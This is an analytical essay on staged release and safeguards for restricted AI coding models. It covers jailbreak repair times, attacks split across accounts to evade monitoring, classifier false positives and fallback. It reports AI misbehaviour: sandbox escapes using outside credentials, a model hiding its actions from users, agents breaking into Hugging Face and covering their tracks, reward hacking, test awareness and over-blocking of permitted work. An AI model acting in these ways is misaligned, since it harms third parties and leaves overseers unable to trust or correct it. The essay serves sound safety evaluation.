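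The result also depends on the harm per user. If each user caused $100,000 of damage a day, even a one-day closure would leave $1 million of harm. Attackers also keep the exploits they have already obtained, so if a single exploit can shut down a hospital, the safeguards have to work the first time.

Clymer and colleagues allow their hypothetical developer one month to respond. That is fast enough in their simulation of a sudden universal jailbreak, where the risk takes three months to pass the threshold. But they chose the month arbitrarily and say it would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. A developer of a coding assistant should probably plan to respond within hours or days.

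The time to closure includes the time before the developer learns the details of the weakness. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government issued its export control directive on 12 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's safeguards. The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern.

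Anthropic suspended the model for everyone that day and trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The suspension limited public exposure to about three days, but it made the model unavailable for 19 days. If the repair took all 19 days and Anthropic had kept the model online, the weakness would have been exposed for about three weeks. In the example where the number of users doubles every week, three weeks of exposure would cause about 20 times as much harm as three days.

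The harm was probably much smaller than that comparison suggests. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration, so an attacker would have gained little by using Fable 5. Anthropic also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The center's agreement is independent support, although Anthropic is the one reporting it.

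The incident is mixed evidence for this premise. Outside researchers found the weakness very early, and Anthropic repaired it. But the government's order, rather than Anthropic's own response, limited public exposure. Anthropic had tuned the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small failure would be less likely to expose something dangerous. It says the Amazon technique got through only requests within this safety margin. The repair also inconvenienced programmers, because the new classifier blocked harmless coding requests more often.

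Anthropic has since proposed grading jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The grade would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still takes, and how easily others can find the method. For example, a jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, would have been severe when the flaw became known in December 2021. It would score 0 today because every scanner can already detect the flaw.

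For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. Both measures are sensible, but a promise to start immediately does not limit how long a weakness stays open. A stronger commitment would be to switch off the affected ability, or the whole model, if the fix took longer than a stated number of hours.

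As of 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Its success in blocking the Amazon technique is therefore weak evidence of how quickly it could block a universal jailbreak. Anthropic can block a narrow jailbreak by training a classifier on one kind of behaviour, but a universal one might force it to change the whole set of safeguards.

### Noticing work split over sessions and accounts

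An attacker who splits up a harmful task might first ask how a program reads a file and later, in a separate conversation, ask why a certain input crashes it. A classifier that checks only one conversation at a time may lack the evidence to block either request.

Misuse is harder to notice when an attacker spreads it over several accounts. Suppose every session has a 5% chance of raising a warning, and staff investigate an account after three warnings. An attacker who needs 40 sessions has about a 32% chance of being investigated if they use one account. If they use 40 accounts for one session each, no account can reach three warnings. The company would have to link the accounts, perhaps through a shared payment method or a shared target.

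It can do that only if it keeps the data. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention with Fable 5 to help it detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and to reduce false alarms. The rule also covered traffic through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic says it will use the data only for safety and never to train new models, will log every time a person looks at it, and will delete almost all of it after 30 days.

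A patient attacker could work for longer than 30 days, so the earliest requests would be deleted before the pattern became clear. Customers with zero-retention agreements are also exempt from having their data stored. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic is testing a system with customers including Salesforce and Stripe that runs automated monitoring on data in the customer's own infrastructure, which could let Anthropic look for misuse without storing the conversations itself. Until the exempt customers adopt this system, there is a gap in monitoring. Large companies with contracts seem less likely than anonymous subscribers to misuse the model, although an employee or someone with a stolen password still could.

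Almost all the support for this premise comes from Anthropic's own statements. The automated attacker could divide a task into pieces, but it worked on its own against one model. None of the tests above measured how often Anthropic would notice a task divided among 20 accounts. The bounty also required the model under attack to do all the key intellectual work, so it didn't cover attackers who would use Fable 5 only for the hardest steps and another model for the rest. A useful independent test would give a red team many accounts and several weeks, and report how much of a task the team completed before Anthropic noticed.

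Distillation poses a similar problem, because a group copying Claude can spread huge numbers of harmless questions over many accounts. Clymer and colleagues' safety case assumes that people outside the company are unlikely to be able to remove the safeguards, but a distilled copy would not have them, even if the original stays well protected.

Fable 5 launched with a classifier that sends suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8, so that groups trying to copy Fable 5 would copy a weaker model instead. In November, Anthropic extended preserved thinking to all API accounts. This feature stops customers from editing Claude's earlier context, which some had done to try to extract its reasoning. Anthropic says its newer techniques cut the data these groups collected by at least 90%, but outsiders cannot check this. Even if the claim is right, a model trained on a tenth of the data may lose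 much less than 90% of the ability.

### Weighing the benefit against the remaining risk

Even if the other premises hold, some risk remains, and the developer has to decide whether the benefit justifies it. The benefit of opening Fable 5 is what users gain beyond what they could already do with Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that in early testing at the payments company Stripe, Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day. Stripe said this would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. This is a customer's account of one task, and Opus 4.8 might also have saved much of that time. But even a much smaller gain would be worth a lot if millions of programmers had it.

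Developers can use such figures in different ways. Under Clymer and colleagues' approach, the added risk must stay below a fixed threshold, however useful the model is. A developer could instead release the model whenever the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm, but this rule could allow far more harm if the model is valuable enough. It also lets a company count its customers' gains against losses to people who never used the product, such as patients at a hospital that attackers shut down. A threshold protects those people better, though someone still has to decide where to set it.

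A developer might argue that its model makes everyone safer on balance because defenders can use it to find and fix flaws. This argument is stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, whose safeguards block much of that security work. The case for opening Fable 5 is mainly that people can use it for ordinary programming and other harmless purposes.

Anthropic's launch materials describe the benefits in detail but do not estimate the remaining harm in money, attacks or lives. The decision to release the model may well have been right, since the safeguards kept most users away from the dangerous abilities and the benefits were probably large. But outsiders can't check whether the benefits outweigh the harm without an estimate of the harm, and Anthropic, which made that judgment, earns money from the release.

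### How much of the safety case is public

Anthropic has published many parts of a safety case for Fable 5. The system card describes the model's abilities, safeguards and tests, including unfavourable results such as the UK institute's progress. A full safety case would also include a limit on acceptable added harm, an estimate of how much harm the release would add, the rate at which monitoring catches divided attacks, and a deadline for fixing serious weaknesses.

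It is unclear whether any company has published a full safety case for opening a restricted model to the public. The example by Clymer and colleagues has all the parts of a safety case, but its developer is hypothetical. Google DeepMind's policy calls for a safety case before some launches, though a company can review one internally without publishing it. Anthropic's Risk Reports may contain more of its argument, but the public version of the August 2026 report has redactions.

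Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of the safeguards' weak points would help attackers. A company could still publish its safety claim, its risk threshold and its deadline for repairs, and let an independent reviewer read the rest. The reviewer could then report publicly whether the evidence supports the claim, without describing how to defeat the safeguards.

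## Telling legitimate coding from preparation for an attack

The safety case for a coding assistant depends on safeguards that stop attackers without blocking other users. Programmers and attackers often make the same requests, so a safety classifier may have very little evidence for telling them apart.

### Three requests about one bug

Suppose a program receives messages over a network and stores each sender's name in 64 bytes of memory. It doesn't check the name's length, so a longer name overwrites whatever comes next in memory.

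A programmer who discovers this error asks a coding assistant to fix it, and the model adds a line that rejects names longer than 64 bytes. Almost nobody would object, although the fix, like the one in OpenBSD, reveals the flaw in unpatched copies.

The programmer then asks for a test that triggers the error. The model writes a script that sends a 200-byte name and confirms that the old version crashes and the new one does not. Programmers keep such tests so that nobody reintroduces the bug. But an input that reliably crashes a program is also a starting point for an exploit. An attacker would keep adjusting the extra bytes until the program ran the attacker's commands instead of crashing.

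Finally, the programmer asks whether the company's server is affected. The model can check which version the server runs, or send it the long name and see how it responds. Both are routine maintenance on the company's own server, but on someone else's, checking the version is reconnaissance and sending the long name is an attack. The script could be identical in both cases except for the address.

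A server's address doesn't show whose it is, since companies often rent their servers. An assistant could ask the user to prove control of a server by placing a file on it, as some issuers of website certificates do, but an intruder who had already broken in could do the same. Intent is even harder to judge, because code works the same way whether its author means to test a system or attack it.

Users can lie about their intentions, so asking them doesn't solve the problem. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that in August attackers used the agent in Cursor, another coding assistant, to attack seven companies after convincing it that a break-in was only a simulation.

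Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Going by its examples, the repair above is benign. The server check is probably low-risk dual use, which the company mostly wants to allow but still often blocks. The test could be benign, or it could be high-risk dual use if it goes far enough beyond a crash to count as exploit development. The fourth category, prohibited use, includes malware.

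The line between permitted and prohibited work is sometimes very fine. Reverse-engineering malware is benign but debugging it is prohibited, although both require the model to work out what the same file does. Fable 5 is also not supposed to find flaws that other public models would miss, but programmers who ask it to review their own code can't know in advance whether the code's flaws are of that kind.

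Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful high-risk work differ in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A classifier usually can't establish either from a conversation, so the verification programmes check the person or organisation instead.

### Two errors and a rare event

A classifier can miss a dangerous request or flag a harmless one. A developer can reduce the misses by blocking requests that look only slightly suspicious, but this also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic says it made its safety margin, the probably harmless requests it blocks on purpose, much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch.

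Because attackers are rare, even an accurate classifier mostly flags honest people. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000,000 sessions are malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 99 malicious sessions and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the flagged sessions are malicious. If it wrongly flags only 0.4% of harmless sessions, that share rises to about 2.4%.

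| Illustrative classifier | Malicious sessions caught | Malicious sessions missed | Harmless sessions flagged | Malicious share of flagged sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, false-alarm rate 1% | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Catches 99%, false-alarm rate 0.4% | 99 | 1 | about 4,000 | 2.4% |
| Catches 90%, false-alarm rate 0.4% | 90 | 10 | about 4,000 | 2.2% |

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one harmless session in 10,000, for half the flagged sessions to be malicious. At a 1% rate, a developer can't reasonably ban everyone the classifier flags, because it would ban about 100 honest users for every attacker. Human review would help, but staff would need about 840 hours to check all 10,100 flagged sessions at five minutes each. The developer therefore needs an automatic response that does little harm when the classifier is wrong.

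### Fallback and refusal

Anthropic's response is fallback, which works in Claude Code roughly as follows:

1. Claude Code sends the user's request to the model, along with material such as files and the results of earlier commands.
2. The two layers of classifiers check the exchange.
3. If the classifiers find a request in a blocked area, they prevent Fable from answering.
4. Anthropic's system passes the request to another model, which answers if its own safeguards allow it.
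5. The user receives a notice that the model has changed.

Fable 5 passed all flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.2 still passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 but, as Help Net Security reports, sends flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5. A biology student whose request is flagged by mistake should therefore get a better answer than they would have in June.

Material the model reads may trigger the switch, even if the user didn't write it. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article about Opus 5, explains that the checks on that model cover everything it reads, including memory, files, search results and connected tools. Fable's classifiers have the same two-stage design, so they may work the same way. If so, a programmer could trigger fallback by asking an innocent question about a folder that contains an old exploit.

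Fallback usually hurts an honest user less than a refusal does. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than a refusal from Fable. In the illustration above, the first classifier's 9,999 false alarms would lead to some weaker answers in 9,999 sessions, instead of at least one unanswered request in each. Fallback also gives an attacker little, because anyone who can select Fable can select Opus 4.8 directly.

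Fallback makes it harder to know which model did the work. Le Goff points out in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that choosing Fable in the menu doesn't establish which model wrote a particular answer. He advises people who compare models to check the name in the interface when it reports a switch. This matters in long coding tasks, where one program could contain code from both models and the weaker one may have written the part that handles passwords.

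A refusal is easier to notice, but it can interrupt more than one answer. If a coding assistant splits a task among several copies of a model, an error in one copy can stop the whole job.

In OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, the user can approve some actions that the monitor for GPT-6 Astra has stopped, and the same model can then finish the work, so an honest programmer doesn't have to accept a weaker answer. But the programmer has to be there to approve the action, which is inconvenient for a task meant to run overnight. This approval step also protects users from a model's mistakes better than it protects other people from a malicious user, who would approve the action. OpenAI therefore still needs to block some requests, such as those for exploits, whatever the user says.

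It is unclear which product interrupts more legitimate work. OpenAI's advanced security test covered requests that OpenAI largely intends to block for ordinary users, so it provides little evidence of how often Codex stops someone fixing a login page.

### What the published rates measure

Anthropic has described changes in Fable's blocking several times, but has not always counted the same thing.

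| Date in 2026 | Reported result | What Anthropic counted or described |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Under 5% | Sessions in which Fable 5's safeguards triggered |
| 30 June | More false alarms in routine coding and debugging | The effect of a new classifier, without a figure |
| 7 August | About 85% fewer | Fable 5's biology-related fallbacks, compared with before an update |
| 1 September | Fewer false positives | Fable 5.1 compared with Fable 5 at launch |
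| 9 November | About 55% fewer | Fable 5.2's blocks compared with Fable 5.1's |

The June figure counts every fallback, including the correct ones, as The Hacker News (2026) notes. It is therefore an upper limit on the disruption, not a false-alarm rate. The sessions could include attackers, honest penetration testers whose work Anthropic intends to block, and programmers whose requests the classifier misjudged. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which would cover only the misjudged requests. The illustration above also counts honest penetration testers as false alarms. By that broader definition, nearly all the sessions in the June figure were probably false alarms, because attackers are rare.

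Anthropic published the June figure on launch day, so it must have come from use before general release. The figure also averages over all kinds of work, and Tech Jacks Solutions objected in June that a rate that looks small overall can be high for a particular team's requests. If 2% of sessions involved network security and the classifiers triggered in half of those, the overall rate would rise by only one percentage point, but people who do that work would lose Fable in half their sessions.

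In August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reported an 85% reduction, based on Anthropic's own testing across its products. The company expected the largest effect on everyday health and educational questions. In September, Axios reported that Fable 5.1 would bring 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. Both figures may describe the same improvement, so multiplying them could count it twice.

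The November figures come from early testing in Claude's chat product, Claude Code and Cowork (Anthropic's assistant for office work). Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If nearly all blocks were in these two areas, an overall fall of 55% implies that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55. This estimate is rough because Anthropic rounded the figures, but cybersecurity blocks seem to have still been more common than biology blocks in November, even after the larger reduction.

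Reducing the June figure by 55%, to about 2%, does not give the share of sessions in which Fable 5.2 falls back. The June figure describes Fable 5, but the 55% reduction is relative to Fable 5.1, which had different safeguards. The June figure also counts sessions, while the November figure counts blocks, and one session can contain several. For example, if 5 of 100 sessions contain four blocks each, there are 20 blocks. A 55% reduction leaves nine, which could be spread over all five sessions or confined to three, so the share of sessions with a block could stay at 5% or fall to 3%.

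The 60% reduction in blocks may also include blocks that were correct. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* describes it as a reduction in unnecessary blocks, but Help Net Security reports it as a reduction in cybersecurity blocks generally.

### What developers and testers have found

Developers' complaints support Anthropic's admission that its classifiers block ordinary work. Tech Jacks Solutions relayed reports that Fable 5 might flag routine requests about system configuration or software built around language models. The model returned in July with a new classifier. Three days later, Antipov (2026) reported in *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру. «Восставшая из пепла» Claude Fable 5 разочаровала пользователей* that users were disappointed because the model blocked programmers' requests that posed no real threat.

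TecnoAndroid describes a case involving Fable 5.1 but doesn't say who experienced it. A user asked for access to a cloud server, and the system classed the request as high-risk and sent it to Opus 4.8, although Fable itself had set up the cloud account. Fable's earlier work contained evidence that the user controlled the account, but the classifier either had no access to it or gave it too little weight.

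Le Goff reports that in an independent evaluation, Fable 5.2 switched models when asked for a plan to make an application harder to attack. This looks like another false alarm, because Anthropic lists defensive configuration as benign.

These cases show what kinds of work the classifiers interrupt, but not how often. People are more likely to write about a blocked request than about one that went through, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to the rate.

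A small pseudonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, provides a false-positive rate. The tester used Claude Code to put 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. The safeguards blocked 43 (36%). Opus 4.8 answered all 120 under the same conditions, so Fable's classifiers probably caused the blocks.

All 43 blocks were in four subjects: high-school biology (15 of 15), virology (11), college chemistry (9) and college medicine (8). One blocked question asked about natural selection in giraffes. Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security had no blocks. The overall rate of 36% therefore depends heavily on the tester's choice of subjects.

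Much of the biology result follows from a policy Anthropic had announced, under which Fable 5 used a fallback for most biology and chemistry requests at launch. The August update was partly meant to help with educational questions, so repeating the test would probably show fewer blocks.

None of the 15 computer security questions was blocked, which is mildly reassuring, but the true block rate for similar questions could still be as high as about 18%. The test also used textbook questions, which Anthropic classifies as benign, and included no requests to repair a program or check a server. It is therefore weak evidence of how often Fable interrupts security-related coding.

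The blocks appeared as errors, without a fallback to Opus 4.8. Outdated software may have caused this, because the test used Claude Code 2.1.161 and Fable needs at least 2.1.170, according to Anthropic's help page. A programmer with an outdated version could have had a much worse experience than Anthropic intended.

Anthropic's classifiers seem to have become less restrictive since then. According to the system card for Fable 5.1, that model's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a system card commentary, thezvi writes that by November Fable 5.2 had cyber safeguards similar to those of Opus 5.5, the model Anthropic recommends for most coding. Interruptions may therefore now be less of a reason for programmers to avoid Fable.

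### How to show that fewer blocks are safe

Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, but the fall in blocks doesn't show whether this is true. In the illustrative table, reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.4% cuts the number of flagged sessions by about 59%. The cut is still about 59% if the classifier also misses ten attackers instead of one.

The block rate can fall because the classifier has become more accurate, because the developer has reduced the safety margin or allowed a new kind of request, or because users have stopped asking for things they expect to be blocked. A developer should therefore publish any rule changes alongside the new rate. Otherwise, readers might mistake a decision to allow more vulnerability research for an improvement in accuracy.

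The most useful evidence would come from running the old and new classifiers on the same requests. The developer would publish the share of harmful requests each one missed and the share of harmless requests each one blocked. Testers would have to supply the harmful requests, because misses are hard to find in real use. In the illustration, the first classifier leaves one malicious session among about 990,000 unflagged sessions. If staff reviewed 10,000 of those at random, they would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

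The harmful requests should include disguised ones, since a new classifier could catch openly harmful requests as well as the old one does but miss more of the disguised ones. The harmless requests should include difficult cases from everyday programming, such as the crash test and the server check above. Outside security experts should decide which requests are harmful before they see how the classifiers responded.

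The test also has to be large enough. Suppose the old classifier misses 1% of harmful requests and the new one misses 2%, so twice as many get through. If the developer tested each classifier on a separate random sample, it would need about 2,300 harmful requests per classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would probably need fewer if it tested both classifiers on the same requests. A test with 100 harmful requests would often miss the change.

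Anthropic has reported both kinds of error for another model, Claude Sonnet 5. According to its system card, on cybersecurity test cases in Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused harmless ones more often. These results concern the model's own refusals, but Anthropic could report its classifiers' errors in the same way.

The developer should report rates for Claude Code separately from those for chat and office work, where people probably ask for fewer exploits and crash tests. It should also state how many sessions and requests it counted, so that readers can compare later versions. It could publish all this without releasing the test requests, which attackers might use to practise. If an independent tester ran the same private set of test requests on Claude Code and Codex, programmers could find out which one interrupts them more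 and whether that one also stops more attacks.

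## Holding a model back because of how it behaves

Vetting and safety classifiers guard against users who want to do harm. A model can also do harm while working for an honest user, by exceeding its instructions or entering a system without permission. In its September account of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, OpenAI treated the two dangers separately and noted that a model's own unauthorised actions are a risk during internal development as well as after release. By the end of the month, the company had shelved another model because of how it behaved.

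### Why vetting does little against overstepping

Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant to find out why a nightly report has stopped arriving. The report comes from a database that the assistant has no permission to open. A well-behaved model tries what it is allowed to do, then tells the programmer that it needs access. A badly behaved one finds a colleague's password in an old settings file, logs in and repairs the report. The programmer's request is harmless, so neither a classifier that looks for malicious requests nor a background check on the programmer would have prevented this.

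The number of such incidents depends on how many tasks the model does and how often it oversteps. If it oversteps in one task in 10,000, and 200 vetted organisations each run 5,000 tasks a day, there will be about 100 incidents a day, even if every user is honest.

Vetting users helps a little. Security professionals probably keep better logs and backups than the average subscriber and notice sooner when a model has gone too far. Admitting fewer users also means the model does fewer tasks. But vetted users tend to give it riskier work. For example, a penetration tester may let the model break into one server. If it then moves on to another company's neighbouring server, it has fewer safeguards than an ordinary subscriber's model would have.

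| Measure | Against misuse by a user | Against overstepping by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting users | Keeps out many people with bad intentions | Little effect, apart from better supervision |
| Blocking dangerous requests | Stops many users who ask for an exploit | Little effect when the request is harmless |
| Isolating the model from other systems | Limited, because a user can carry the results elsewhere | Strong, as long as the isolation holds |
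| Monitoring the model's actions | Catches some misuse | Catches some overstepping, if the monitor knows what the model may do |
| Training the model to stay within its scope | Limited, because a malicious user can authorise the harmful task | Addresses the cause |

Staged access can still produce useful evidence about a model's conduct, because the model stays the same when the users change. If 200 organisations ran 1,000 tasks each and the model never overstepped, the upper bound on its rate of overstepping would be 3 in 200,000 by the rule of three, or about one task in 67,000. That bound holds for the public only if somebody would have noticed each incident and the public's tasks resemble the organisations' tasks.

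### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due to launch in ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it told users about the work it had done. Rai, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions.

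Acting without permission and failing to disclose it are worse together. A programmer who is told that the assistant used a colleague's password can have the password changed and check what else the model touched, but won't know to do either if the assistant says only that the report works again.

Jain also described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Reducing laziness might make a model more likely to exceed its scope, because training that rewards finished tasks teaches it to get past obstacles, and some obstacles are limits that somebody set on purpose. But if training punished every attempt to get past an obstacle, the model would stop at the first error message. A good assistant has to work out whether a server refuses a connection because it has crashed or because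 the assistant isn't allowed to access it.

Restricting the model to vetted customers, as OpenAI later did with GPT-6 Cyber, would have been a weak remedy because the model might exceed its authority during ordinary work. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, the company planned instead to keep the base model and train it further for later versions.

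The announcement came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially useful to the company. It is therefore fairly good evidence that tests of behaviour can stop a release, although they did not stop the next one.

### What had improved by November

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after announcing the decision on GPT-6.1. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the model was available in ChatGPT and Codex, with access from launch for subscribers to plans including Plus, Pro and Enterprise. Like GPT-6 Astra, it has a Critical rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened the default limits on security work so much that the new model is less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security tasks.

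The main findings on behaviour come from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). They compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes and criticises the card's highlights.

| What OpenAI tested | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Most alignment tests, especially long tasks with tools | Similar |
| Telling the user about known obstacles | Worse: it left them out more often |
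| Signs that the model recognised a test | More |
| Monitoring of its written reasoning | Less reliable in some tests |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Worse at first, after which OpenAI adjusted what the model refuses |

Alignment here means that a model acts as its developer and users intend. On most of these tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than the model programmers were already using. It may still have improved on GPT-6.1 Astra, which Asianet Newsable reports had regressed on key safety measures compared with earlier versions. A model that performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra has therefore probably recovered much of that loss.

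That inference is weaker for honest reporting, which was one of the reasons for holding GPT-6.1 back. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra even though it failed to mention obstacles more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Infobae reports that OpenAI is investigating the cause. Leaving out obstacles may be a milder fault than a model misreporting its own actions. A model that doesn't mention a test it could not run has misled the programmer, but it has not necessarily accessed anyone's database. Still, a programmer who is told that a payment page is finished, but not that the model could not connect to the payment service, may put a broken page online.

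thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the task of aligning models to become harder. There is also a simpler reason for concern. In an OpenAI test on recent flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, GPT-6.2 Astra got its own code to run in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. If two models overstep equally often, the one that is better at breaking into systems can do more damage each time.

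An outside test was more favourable. The security firm Gray Swan measured reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a gap in the scoring without doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, the lowest rate of any model tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Gray Swan must have run the scenarios several times, since one failure in 25 would be 4%, but 25 scenarios still cover only a small range of situations. A model that rarely cheats on tests could also still exceed its permissions, which is a related but different fault.

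### Anthropic's weakened sandbox

Anthropic has measured overstepping more directly. A sandbox is an isolated environment meant to keep a model away from the rest of a computer or network. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic deliberately weakened one and gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in it, most of which they could solve only by escaping.

Mythos 5, the restricted model from June, used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.1 did so in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Two generally available models had similarly low rates, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5.

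Of 1,800 scenarios, 39% is about 700 and 3.1% is about 56. If the scenarios were independent, the true rate for Mythos 5.2 would probably lie between 2.3% and 3.9%. Its tiny lead over Opus 5.5 could therefore be due to chance, but the fall since Mythos 5 is too large for chance to explain.

The rates are a poor guide to how often a model oversteps in everyday work, because the scenarios offered a temptation and usually no legitimate solution. If one coding task in 1,000 put a model in such a position, a model with Mythos 5's rate would overstep in about one task in 2,600, and one with Mythos 5.2's rate in about one in 32,000. At either rate, overstepping would be rare for one programmer but not across the millions of people a company may serve.

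The result for Mythos 5 probably also applies to Fable 5, which is the same model with extra safeguards. Those safeguards were mainly against dangerous requests and are unlikely to have made the model much better at staying in a sandbox. If so, the public got a model that overstepped in more than a third of these scenarios, even though Anthropic had withheld the abilities that users might misuse. By this measure, the model available to the public was much safer in November than in June, for reasons unrelated to vetting.

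### When a model suspects a test

Both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were in a test than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real settings harder to predict.

Suppose a model oversteps in 1% of the scenarios it believes are tests and 20% of those it believes are real work. If an early version recognises 10% of the test scenarios, its measured rate is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 20%, or 18.1%. If a later version with the same two rates recognises 90% of the test scenarios, its measured rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. The measured rate falls by a factor of about six, but both versions still overstep in 20% of the scenarios they believe are real work.

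Nothing suggests that this is what happened between Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, and Anthropic may well have trained the newer model to behave better. But the sandbox rates alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. Suspicion could also make a model behave worse in a test. If it takes the scenario for a puzzle, it might assume that escaping is the intended solution and do something it would never do on a customer's network. A developer cannot simply correct for the error without knowing its direction.

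A partial check is to compare scenarios in which the model voiced suspicion with those in which it did not. If it oversteps equally often in both, suspicion probably matters less. But a model can recognise a test without saying so, and thezvi writes that GPT-6 Astra has already done this.

A better approach is to observe the model in real work or something very close to it. For the system card of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its employees had given Codex. Astra drew roughly half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reviewed records of its employees' use of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, monitored the model during training, and studied its internal workings. It also had three outside organisations test the model, including the AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic concluded that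 the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations was low. That conclusion is stronger than one based on the sandbox alone, because a model that suspects it is being tested would not distort every kind of evidence equally.

Tests of behaviour can also disagree for reasons unrelated to suspicion. OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, in which a model faces a very hard task and could try to compromise the surrounding security systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, tried this in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that in simulations from a study the AI Security Institute published on 28 September, GPT-6 Astra spontaneously carried out cyberattacks at significantly higher rates than GPT-5.6 Sol.

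Both results can be right because the situations were different. A model can learn to avoid one kind of shortcut and still take another. Taken alone, OpenAI's honeypot result suggests that Astra is the safer model by a wide margin, while the institute's study suggests the opposite. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

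### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly secure test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also tried to cover their tracks, according to Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that about 700 agents took part. The attack came from the agents during testing, not from a malicious customer, so deciding whom to admit after testing would have been too late to prevent it.

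Yeni Şafak also reports that an experimental version of Astra gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure during internal testing, and that staff did not detect this immediately. Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests.

OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. If so, the models available to customers had stronger safeguards against this kind of break-in than the models the company was testing. Using weaker safeguards internally makes sense if the main danger is misuse, since a company trusts its own researchers more than strangers. But if the model may do harm on its own, this makes much less sense, because researchers are running the newest and least understood models with the fewest checks.

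OpenAI has since changed how it handles models before release. The Astra work it had paused in August had to move to more secure environments before resuming, and OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work. OpenAI now stages access among its own employees too. A new Astra model must pass alignment tests before they can use it, then goes through a period of restricted use before it becomes more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI also built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

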